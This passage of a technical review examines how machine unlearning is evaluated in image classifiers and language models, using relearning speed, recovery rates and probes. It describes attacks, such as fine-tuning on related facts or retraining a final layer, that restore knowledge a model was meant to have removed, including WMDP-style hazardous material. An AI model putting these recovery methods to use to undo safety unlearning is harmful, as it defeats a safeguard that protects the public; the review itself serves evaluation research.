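| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

Gradient ascent stopped the network from recognising the target while rotating its weights by less than about 4 degrees on average. The target was also easy to bring back, in many cases without any examples of it. Language models can recover in a similar way. According to MATS, a research training programme, Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning on other facts restored 88% of the original accuracy.

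The distance of about 1 for distillation is weaker evidence than it looks. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so a second network trained on the full formula from new random weights would probably be just as far from the first, despite having learned the target. There is better evidence that distillation left the target out: the new network started without it and never trained on examples of it. It could have learned about the target only from the original network's answers to other inputs.

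That network's failure to recover when trained on all clauses is harder to interpret, because those data include the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new arrangement of weights could not easily fit another clause. The test was also short, and its learning rate was 50 times lower than the one used for distillation. A network that had never learned the target might well learn it from the same data eventually.

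The experiment with feature B exposes a weakness in the criterion for recovery. The criterion counts how many examples of the target a network labels "true" but ignores false positives, so a network that labelled everything "true" would pass. Fine-tuning only on examples that satisfy some clause could push a network that way. The distilled networks are a partial control, because the same training on the other clauses brought none of them to 80%. A general drift towards "true" should have affected them too, although their different weights may have made them less prone to it.

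### Does recovery reverse the unlearning step?

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways training on other clauses might restore the target. Unlearning may have been so shallow that almost any small change undoes it, or the clauses may share so much of the network that improving the others moves the target's weights back to where they were.

To distinguish these, they compared two changes in each neuron's weights for the variables of one clause. The first, $d_0$, leads from the unlearned network back to the original. The second, $d_f$, is the change that fine-tuning produced. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

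$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}.$$

This measure, the parallel fraction, equals 1 if fine-tuning moved the weights exactly along the line of the unlearning step. A change in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. In networks unlearned with a task vector, training on the other clauses gave averages between 0.96 and 1.00. Random drift therefore cannot explain the movement, and Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original weights.

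However, the measure does not fully establish reversal, because it ignores whether the weights moved back toward their original values or further away. Suppose unlearning lowered four weights by 0.1 each. Raising all four by 0.05 gives a fraction of 1, but so does lowering them by another 0.05. The returning ability to recognise the target makes reversal much more likely, but a signed version of the measure would have shown the direction.

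A high fraction could also come from the symmetry of the task. The variables of a clause play identical roles, so training often changes their weights by similar amounts. If unlearning lowers four weights equally and later training raises them equally for some unrelated reason, the fraction is still 1. This may be why clauses that were never targets also scored 0.96 or more. Fine-tuning an original network without unlearning anything first would show how much of the effect is due to symmetry.

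Training on the other clauses restored the target clause sooner and more often when the clauses had variables in common, which supports the idea that shared structure matters. For gradient ascent, the median recovery time fell from 37 epochs to 25, and the share of networks that did not recover fell from 54% to 17%. With task vectors, every network recovered, after a median of 6 epochs. Of the distilled networks, 94% still did not recover.

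### What decides the outcome

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of training on retained data. Training on the other outputs nearly removed feature B, but training on the other clauses often restored the target clause. This is probably because each feature in the autoencoder has its own output, so B could only interfere with the other features. All clauses of a formula share one output, and weights that help the network answer "true" for one clause may help with another. A language model's facts also share an output layer, but they interfere with one another by using the same directions, so either effect is possible.

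Unlearning may not change the weights much even when it is free to do so. Kodama and colleagues did not report freezing any part of their networks, but gradient ascent and task vectors still left the original structure in place. Gradient ascent ran for only 70 steps and task vectors for 50, and neither method rewarded the network for getting the other clauses right. B, by contrast, faded over thousands of steps of training that favored its removal.

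Gradient ascent can also erase an example more cleanly than it erased these clauses. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* relies on training examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In the linear case, training leads towards weights of the form

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label (1 or −1) and $\lambda_i$ its influence. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of its own term, and a step of the right size cancels it. The other terms hardly need to change because their examples barely overlap with the deleted one. Superposition creates overlap, so the same step would disturb what the network has to keep.

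The contrast between editing old weights and starting from new ones does appear in a larger model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean. They then trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English, until the outputs were nearly identical. When trained on Korean again, it regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to do the same imitation, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both imitators had been trained to match the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

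Other results may not carry over to language models. A language model has many layers after the point where it first represents a fact, and a single bias may not control whether the fact reaches the output. Its facts are also rarely independent of the material it must retain, and that independence was the condition for B's disappearance. Recovery speeds depend on the learning rates and on the formulas used, which had four to eight clauses. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and Samanta and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that unlearning proceeds the same way in language models.

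In the small networks, the same suppression loss could either leave a feature recoverable or nearly remove it, depending on which weights were allowed to change. Methods that all made a network miss the same clause could also leave very different weights. In a language model, the experimenter does not know which weights hold Carmen Montenegro's genre, and so cannot rule out in advance either that suppression will leave it recoverable or that it will nearly remove it.

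## Relearning speed

People often find that a poem they can no longer recite takes less time to learn again than it took at first, which suggests that some trace of it had survived. Researchers apply similar reasoning to unlearned models:

1. A network relearns knowledge it still stores faster than it learns knowledge it never had.
2. This unlearned model relearned the target knowledge fast.
3. Therefore the model had still stored that knowledge.

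The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus turned the idea into a measurement in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then memorised the same lists again. If a list takes time $L$ at first and $R$ later, the saving is

$$\frac{L-R}{L}.$$

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the saving is 40%. The saving can be positive even when a person can't recall any syllables, so the method can detect memories that a recall test misses. The counterpart in machine unlearning is relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps until accuracy on the forgotten data returns. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, who worked on selective forgetting in deep networks in 2020, are among the researchers who used this measure, according to Deeb and Roger.

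Ebbinghaus had an obvious value for $L$, because the same person had learned the same list before. There is no obvious value for a language model, because it learned its facts somewhere in a long pretraining run, when it was less capable than it is now. Almost any finished model would learn a new fact with less effort, so the comparison has to come from a second model that has the same general abilities but lacks the fact.

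### Fast compared with what?

Premise 1 compares two speeds, but premise 2 includes only one, and a model without the knowledge can also learn it quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a language model with about a billion weights on web text, after removing the fifth of the text with the most medical content. They then fine-tuned it on biomedical papers from PubMed. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly 0.0005% of the amount used in pretraining, its loss on such papers fell to that of a model pretrained on all the text. The filtered model had presumably already learned most of what it needed from the remaining text, including grammar, scientific style and a good deal of biology.

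Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do include a retrained model. They also measure the whole course of relearning instead of the time to a single threshold:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl[\Phi_t - \Phi^*\bigr].$$

$\Phi_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ rounds of relearning, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. For image classifiers, Tran and Woo add up the error rate over 100 passes through the forget set, so a score of 45 means an average error rate of about 45%. The last column below shows the savings calculated from their scores, with the retrained model's score as $L$.

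| Model | Relearning score | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 44.91 | 0% |
| Unlearned by training on random labels | 30.82 | 31% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original ones | 8.37 | 81% |
| Unlearned by further training on the retain set alone | 4.32 | 90% |

Part of the seemingly large savings may come from a lower starting error. The score counts the initial error as well as the rate at which it falls, so a model that starts with a lower error gets a better score even if it learns no faster. Unlearned models often start with a lower error than the retrained model. In one of Tran and Woo's experiments, the retrained model classified 47.0% of the forget set correctly before any relearning, compared with 60.9% for the model trained further on the retain set and 64.2% for SCRUB's model.

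Starting all models from the same forget-set accuracy would help, but models with equal accuracy can still differ in how strongly they prefer the wrong answer. Suppose again that a model must choose between historical fiction and romance as Carmen Montenegro's genre, and that training adjusts the two logits directly with a step size of 1. A short run of gradient ascent might lower the gap (the right genre's logit minus the wrong one's) to −2.2, and a long run might lower it to −26.6. Both models always choose the wrong genre, so they have the same accuracy. Ordinary training on the right answer raises the gap by at most 2 per step, so the first model prefers the right genre after 2 steps and the second after 14. The extra steps reverse the larger change that the long run made to the logits, and they don't measure how much information either model has lost.

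### When the training data contain the answers

Training on the forget set can also teach the model the facts from scratch, so the speed of recovery depends partly on how easy the facts are to learn.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used three kinds of data for this reason. After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned each model on the forget set, on retain-set data from the same domain, or on unrelated text, each time using as many examples as the forget set contained. Their main tests removed arXiv abstracts and computer code from the language model Yi-6B, and mathematical reasoning data from Qwen-2.5-7B.

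They classify the results by two questions: whether unlearning also damaged the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, and whether relearning brought the forgotten knowledge back. If $E(\theta, \mathcal{T}_f)$ is the performance of weights $\theta$ on the forgotten task, the second question concerns

$$\Delta_r = E(\theta_0, \mathcal{T}_f) - E(\theta_r, \mathcal{T}_f),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_r$ the weights after relearning. Forgetting is reversible if this difference is close to zero, and irreversible if it stays large. The two questions give four regimes.

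| Regime | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Only forget-set performance falls | It returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Forget-set and retain-set performance both collapse | Performance returns |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Both collapse | Performance stays low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Only forget-set performance falls | It stays low |

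A single unlearning request usually led to the first regime. With gradient ascent and a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 71.0% and 66.2%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set restored it to about 77%. "Non-catastrophic" is a generous label for this result, since unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 7 to 13 points.

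Repeated unlearning requests did more damage. At moderate settings, gradient ascent and random labels caused a general collapse that relearning could reverse. Prompt attacks, jailbreaks, five worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore these models. Relearning is therefore a more sensitive test than these, at least for badly damaged models. In other runs, even relearning did not restore either kind of performance.

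Developers want the fourth regime. Xu and colleagues report one case, which they describe only as seemingly irreversible. Their caution is justified because their protocol allows only brief fine-tuning on a limited dataset. A longer attack or a better learning rate might still recover the knowledge.

Their definition of reversibility also compares the relearned model with the original, not with a model that never had the data. If one pass over the forget set is enough to teach the material, even a model perfectly retrained without it would count as having forgotten reversibly. A return to the original accuracy after training on the forget set is compatible with both erasure and suppression. Recovery from unrelated data is much better evidence that the knowledge was still stored, because that data doesn't contain the answers. The forget set provides the weakest evidence of storage, but Xu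 and colleagues found that it restored performance with the fewest examples, while retain-set and unrelated data worked more slowly.

It is not obvious why training on unrelated text brings back a fact. Xu and colleagues observed that small changes near the output can spoil a model's scores while its internal features stay intact. Training on any ordinary text favours sensible predictions, so it could repair this damage near the output and make stored facts usable again. Another explanation may be that the training partly reverses the changes to the weights. In the networks that learned logical clauses, training on other clauses seemed to move the weights back towards their original values.

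A third possibility is that unlearning taught the model to react to the form of a question. Training on harmless questions with the same sentence structure would then weaken the reaction, even if their subject was unrelated to the forgotten facts. An experimenter could test this by varying form and subject separately. In each case, giving a retrained model the same harmless training would show how much of the improvement comes from general practice.

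### Testing on facts that the training leaves out

Deeb and Roger avoid most of these problems by measuring how much knowledge returns instead of how quickly it returns. Their test on independent facts randomly divides the facts to be forgotten into $T$, which an attacker may use, and $V$, which the attacker tries to recover. The developer's method has to remove both groups, and the best method would be the one that leaves the least for the best attacker to find:

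$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\,\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{T,V}\Bigl[\mathrm{Acc}_V\bigl(A_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ are the weights after a method has unlearned both groups, $A_T$ is an attack that may use $T$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_V$ is accuracy on $V$, averaged over random divisions. Since nobody can try every possible attack, Deeb and Roger use one called retraining on T, in which they fine-tune the model on the questions in $T$ and then test it on those in $V$.

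Each of the four datasets has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, form $T$, and the remaining 157 questions form $V$. Three datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subject groups that share little information, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth pairs random names with random birth years, which the model has to learn by fine-tuning before it can forget them.

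Most experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The unlearning data stated each fact in plain text, whereas retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options, so a method couldn't succeed by disrupting one question format. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on a sentence for each incorrect answer. They set the strength of each method so accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. For the attack, they made six passes through $T$ at each of six learning rates and kept the best result, averaged over two choices of $V$.

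They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Retraining often recovered facts even when unlearning included no retain-set term, so the need to preserve other abilities does not seem to explain why the facts survived unlearning.

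The birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%.

These percentages can overstate how much knowledge remains because the recovery rate does not subtract the effect of guessing. Suppose the original model answers 60% of the questions in $V$ correctly and the unlearned model recovers to 52.8%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained 79% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the knowledge is still there.

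For the birthdays, the correction supports erasure. The control model, which had never learned them, reached at most 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% may come from keeping the best of many results on a small test. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so a rate below 35% means that little, if any, knowledge was recovered.

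Such a low rate could also mean that the attack can't uncover well-hidden facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model they knew still contained the facts. They froze the second half of the layers and trained the first half on random birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Unlearning could not change the weights that had learned the birthdays, so the information had to remain.

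The retain set in this control consisted of other random birthdays, which pushed the model to suppress particular people's birth years instead of birth years in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and left it at 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%.

In the two gradient difference experiments, retraining recovered most of the birthdays when the method could change only the later layers, but few or none when it could change every layer. The simplest explanation is that, with access to every layer, gradient difference damaged the birthdays in the weights where fine-tuning had stored them. It may instead have hidden them in a way that this retraining attack can't undo, and the experiments also used different retain sets, so the evidence for erasure is good but not conclusive.

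Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. If so, tests on invented people, such as the fictional authors in TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for the knowledge that worries developers most, because models learn about invented people through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of invented people and leave the general question open.

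The method misses skills and separately hidden facts, and its results also depend on the details of the attack. Fine-tuning on the question, the answer's letter and the answer's text recovered more knowledge than the other versions tested.

### The optimizer sets part of the speed

Measuring relearning time requires choosing an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. This choice can affect how two models' relearning times compare, even when the models contain exactly the same information.

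If the loss on the forget set is shaped like a bowl that is steep in one direction and shallow in another, plain gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the shallow one. With a step size of $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest curvature and $\lambda_d$ the smallest, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the shallow direction by $1-\lambda_d/\lambda_1$. That distance shrinks to a tenth in about 22 steps if the condition number, $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, is 10, and in about 230 steps if it is 100.

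Tran and Woo use this fact to bound their measure of relearning. For gradient descent with that step size,

$$\text{relearning delay} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\bigl(L_u - L^*\bigr),$$

where $L_u$ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and $L^*$ the lowest loss it can reach. Each step removes at least a fraction $\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the excess loss. The excess therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-(\lambda_d/\lambda_1)t}$, and adding it up over all time gives the right-hand side. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a condition number that does not grow during training. Large networks don't satisfy the first assumption. An upper limit on the delay also can't guarantee that relearning will be slow.

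The unlearning method is designed to slow relearning by raising both factors. Gradient ascent increases the loss, and mixing a little random noise into the weights at each step is meant to increase the condition number. The noise may well destroy some information about the forget set, but a method designed to slow relearning will do well on a test of relearning speed whether or not it destroys any information.

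Step size also affected the results. When Tran and Woo removed whole classes of images and relearned with the smallest of three step sizes, the methods became almost impossible to tell apart, although their ranking mostly stayed the same.

The advantage disappeared in their tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For relearning, these tests used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients and can partly compensate for uneven curvature. Adding gradient ascent and noise to two existing unlearning methods lowered the relearning score from 538.0 to 517.2 for one method and from 530.4 to 506.5 for the other. The lower scores mean that the modified models relearned unwanted images slightly faster than models trained with the original methods.

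Tran and Woo conclude that defences against relearning with Adam need a different design. This is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate the optimizer's effect, because the task and the kind of network also changed. Relearning with each optimizer on the same image classifiers would be a cleaner test.

A fair comparison should also let the attacker tune the settings for each model. Deeb and Roger search over learning rates, and Glarou and Jaggi use whichever learning rate and schedule reach the target loss with the fewest tokens. Without such a search, a model may relearn slowly only because the learning rate suits a different model.

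### Models too damaged to relearn

Collapse can also slow relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. They then gave eleven of the resulting models the same modest amount of relearning.

To see what kind of change each method had made, the researchers used the squared gradient to measure how sensitive the model's loss was to each weight before and after unlearning. They did this separately for the target material and for general text from Wikipedia. A large shift on the target alone suggests a focused change, while a large shift on general text suggests broad damage.

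| Methods | Shift on target material | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with almost no effect | at most 0.1% | below 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five that changed the model without general collapse, including RMU and NPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

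The last column alone is not a reliable measure of how well a method resists relearning. Gradient ascent regained almost nothing, compared with 27.4 points for RMU, but it had wrecked the model, raising its perplexity on general text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) about a thousandfold. The three methods with almost no effect also regained nothing, because there was no loss to recover from.

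The size of a recovery can therefore be judged only against the size of the loss. One method in the middle group had lowered accuracy on the target questions by 9.3% of its original value, so relearning could not have restored much. Across the eleven models, larger shifts on the target material were associated with larger recoveries (rank correlation 0.65). On this evidence, a large shift would be a poor sign of durable removal, and Ataee and Triantafillou do not treat it as one.

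Collapse doesn't always prevent recovery. Xu and colleagues restored some models that had lost both kinds of performance, and Deeb and Roger recovered target facts after RMU had ruined performance on retained material. A severely damaged model may need enough training to produce sensible text again before its remaining knowledge can be detected. Ataee and Triantafillou's test may have used too little training to reach that point. Measuring recall of retained facts during the same run would help show whether the loss was selective.

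### Resistance without absence

Fast relearning shows that knowledge survived, but slow relearning does not show that it is gone, because some methods try to make fine-tuning itself less effective. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. When Deeb and Roger attacked a RepNoise model with a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. An attacker who tried fewer settings could have mistaken the defence for erasure.

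Glarou and Jaggi provide a stronger case against the converse because they compare suppression with never training on the documents. They pretrained models of four sizes on web text after removing the most medical fifth. For a second version of each model, they trained on the same filtered text but added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 steps. For a third, they applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

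The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each version needed to match the loss of a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

| Model size, in weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

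At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens to relearn as the filtered one. But the filtered model's weights never depended on the removed documents. The suppressed model trained on some of them, if only to make them less likely, and may have had to learn to recognise medical text to do so. By the definition based on mutual information, the filtered model has no information about those documents beyond what the remaining text provides, and suppression cannot improve on that. The suppressed model's slower relearning therefore can't show that it has less information about them.

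This argument has a gap, because filtering does not remove all medical knowledge. The classifier misses some documents, and biology texts contain a good deal of medicine. Gradient ascent may have removed some of this remaining knowledge, in which case the suppressed model would know less medicine than the filtered one, despite having seen more medical text. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the delay comes from less residual knowledge or from differently organised representations.

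A worse starting point does not by itself explain the delay. Before fine-tuning, the largest suppressed model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 4.09 above the unfiltered model's. The RMU version's loss was 4.69 above, yet it reached the target loss on PubMed with almost fourteen times fewer tokens. The two methods therefore differ greatly in how easily training undoes them, even though the models had similar starting losses on these questions.

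A smaller experiment shows even more clearly that a higher loss before fine-tuning doesn't always mean slower relearning. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used shared averages in the smallest model, its loss on PubMed text before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 with separate averages. But nearly all the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions needed a little over 1.6 times as many tokens to relearn as a model trained with filtering alone.

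The resistance was also limited in absolute terms. Undoing it took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every version eventually reached the target. The models were small by current standards, and each came from a single pretraining run. These limits matter to anyone who wants to use the method as a defence, but they do little to support the inference that slow relearning means the knowledge was erased.

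Invented medical facts could help identify the cause of the delay. An experimenter could make up drugs and their side effects, then teach them to the filtered and the suppressed model, neither of which could have encountered them in earlier training. If the suppressed model still learned them more slowly, lost facts could not fully explain the delay, though that model might also lack background knowledge that helps with learning new facts.

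## Probe accuracy

A relearning test changes the weights under examination, but a probe leaves them as they are. The experimenter freezes the unlearned model, runs many inputs through it, and records the activations $h$ at one layer with a label $y$ for each input. They then fit a small separate predictor to these pairs, usually a logistic regression:

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

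Fitting changes only the direction $w$ and the number $b$. If the predictor is accurate on inputs not used for fitting, the activations at that layer carry information about the label.

Suppose the probe is trained to predict whether a person was born before 1950, using the people with random birth years in Deeb and Roger's dataset. It could be trained on 628 of them and tested on the other 157. If half were born before 1950, guessing would be 50% accurate on average, but with only 157 people its accuracy can easily fall anywhere between 42% and 58%.

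Experimenters often probe every layer and report the best result, which makes a high score more likely by chance. If 32 layers gave independent results, random guessing would put at least one probe above 58% accuracy nearly half the time. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual chance is lower, but the best score should still be compared with the best score that guessing would produce across the same layers.

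### From activations to weights

If a probe predicts the target from an unlearned model's activations, those activations carry information about it. That alone does not show that the model still stores the knowledge. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so the information may have come from the input. The probe may also have learned the answer from its own training labels.

A network that never trained on airplanes will still respond to the wings, outline and sky in a photograph of one. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which combination of those responses means "airplane", so the link between the features and the class is in the probe rather than the network.

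By contrast, the question "When was this person born?" does not contain the year, and a randomly assigned year cannot be guessed from the name. For a fixed question, the activations depend only on the weights, so

$$I(h;Y)\le I(\theta;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the birth year and $\theta$ the model's weights. If the probe predicts the years of people who were not in its training data, it must be getting that information from the model's weights. It isn't enough to hold back some wordings of each question. A probe that trains on one question about a person and is tested on another can learn to match the name to the year.

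Refitting the probe with shuffled labels shows how high it can score by luck or overfitting. Shuffling also breaks the link between input and label, so this control doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from information in the input itself. To measure that, the experimenter needs to run the same probe on a model that never trained on the target.

### Recognising a class the network never learned

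Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran this control on image classifiers. They used several unlearning methods to remove one or more classes, froze everything below the final layer, and trained a new final layer on the full dataset, including labelled pictures from the removed classes. They used CIFAR-10 and two other photograph collections, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

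The table gives the new layer's accuracy, in percent, on test pictures from the removed classes. With their own final layers, the three unlearned networks recognised at most 5.5% of these pictures, and the retrained network recognised none.

| Network | One CIFAR-10 class | One CIFAR-100 class | 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the removed classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
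| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and retain-set training | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that unlearning often leaves latent traces of the forgotten data. But their retrained network scored 77.4% on a CIFAR-10 class it had never trained on, where guessing would give 10%. They say this happens because features learned for some classes transfer to others. The retrained network's score is therefore the right baseline.

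The evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with random labels left probe accuracy 15 points higher than in the retrained network, which suggests that features learned from the removed class survived. SCRUB and gradient ascent left it lower than in the retrained network. On the CIFAR-100 class, probe accuracy was higher in the retrained network than in the original or any unlearned network. The strongest evidence for suppression comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where all three methods left probe accuracy at least 24 points higher than in the retrained network.

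Comparing the probe's accuracy only with the original network's would be misleading. *ESC* (2025), a paper on another unlearning method, divides the first by the second to calculate a "knowledge retention rate". By that formula, Gao and colleagues' retrained network scores 82% on a CIFAR-10 class it had never learned and 115% on the CIFAR-100 class. *FG-OrIU* (2026) similarly reports that training a new final layer restored 15% to 70% of the original performance after existing unlearning methods. Those percentages can't be read as amounts of surviving knowledge without a retrained baseline.

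### A final layer turned away from its features

The structure of an image classifier's final layer helps explain why a network can fail to recognise a class whose features are still easy to separate. This layer has one row of weights, $w_k$, for each class, and scores a picture by comparing its features with each row. Late in training, pictures from the same class often have nearly identical features, close to the class average $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ points in the same direction as that average. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

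Gao and colleagues prove what gradient ascent with retain-set training does to such a network if the features stay fixed. The rows for the forgotten class $k$ and any retained class $i$ become

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The row for airplanes now points directly away from the features of an airplane picture. Their cosine has fallen from 1 to −1, the lowest possible value, so every other class matches the picture better. They call this feature–classifier misalignment. It is a form of disconnection that is unusually easy to repair, since reversing one row would make the network recognise airplanes again in this idealised case.

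When Gao and colleagues froze a network's features and applied gradient ascent to the final layer alone, accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%. Unlearning with the whole network free to change also gave zero on the removed class, and 92.9% on the others. Changing the final layer was therefore enough to eliminate accuracy on the class, and it was impossible to tell from the outputs that all the features were still there.

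Networks that were free to change may not have changed in the same way. Gao and colleagues measured the angle between each class's row and its average features. The forgotten class became strongly misaligned, while the retained classes stayed mostly aligned. They also classified each picture by the nearest class average, without using the final layer. This method recognised 80.3% of pictures from the removed CIFAR-10 class after training on random labels, compared with 47.1% in the retrained network. Misalignment therefore seems to explain much of the apparent forgetting, at least for random labels.

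Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, describe a similar pattern as shallow forgetting: the model's responses change, but its internal representations keep enough information to restore the forgotten data or behaviour. They tested 12 methods on networks that had to forget three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each unlearned network, they found the matrix that best turned its features back into the original network's:

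$$W^*=\arg\min_W\sum_x\lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x)-W f_{\text{unl}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

They then passed the converted features to the original final layer. Finding the matrix took about six seconds, and the procedure restored much of the lost performance for nearly every method. In an August 2026 revision covering 14 methods, Jung and colleagues report that the procedure brought accuracy on the forget set to within 5–15% of the original model's.

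This test takes both its target features and its final layer from the original network. Jung and colleagues also ran it on a retrained network and found some recovery, though less than with most unlearning methods. Only recovery beyond the retrained network's is evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind.

Another of their attacks has the same problem. It reconstructed forgotten pictures from almost every network, including the retrained one, which had never trained on them. The attackers had supplied a gradient calculated from each picture, and the attack could recover the picture from that gradient.

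### Text that gives the label away

Language models can also retain knowledge after unlearning. *Suppression is not Deletion* studies code models that recommend deprecated functions, which a software library is phasing out. It tests four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain-set term, on models with about seven billion weights. At every unlearning checkpoint, linear probes distinguished deprecated from current functions about as well as they did in the base model. A little fine-tuning also made the models use deprecated functions again, in two model families and with two libraries.

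Probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the base model, which shows that unlearning did not remove the information the probes used. But that information may not have been knowledge of the library. Deprecated and current functions usually have different names, and those names are in the input, so a probe could learn to distinguish them by spelling. Probing a model that never trained on code using the library would provide the missing baseline. The return of deprecated functions after fine-tuning is better evidence of stored knowledge, as long as the fine-tuning data did not contain them.

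In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) try to rule out such clues. They pair texts that a language model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases that it can't. A probe trained on a single pair scores 100% on every model by recognising the words. Rupa and Andy therefore train on several pairs and test on a pair left out of training, so the probe has to find something that memorised texts have in common. They also run the same procedure on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases and subtract that accuracy from the original result.

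On Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, the remaining gap averaged 0.323 across layers. A version with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, still had an average gap of 0.188, so more than half of the effect came from the architecture and the texts. Rupa and Andy acknowledge this and rely on the deeper layers, where training made more difference. In the last layer, the gap was 0.241 with trained weights and −0.042 with random ones.

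Rupa and Andy then made the model unlearn the memorised texts. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning and the same after gradient ascent, NPO or training to reply "I don't know". RMU lowered it to 0.857. With seven memorised texts and seven paraphrases, these scores correspond to 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14. They also shuffled the labels and took the best score from five layers, counting a probe that was always wrong as always right. At least one shuffled trial in twenty reached 0.929. The sample is too small to show much about whether traces of the texts survived unlearning, though they may well have.

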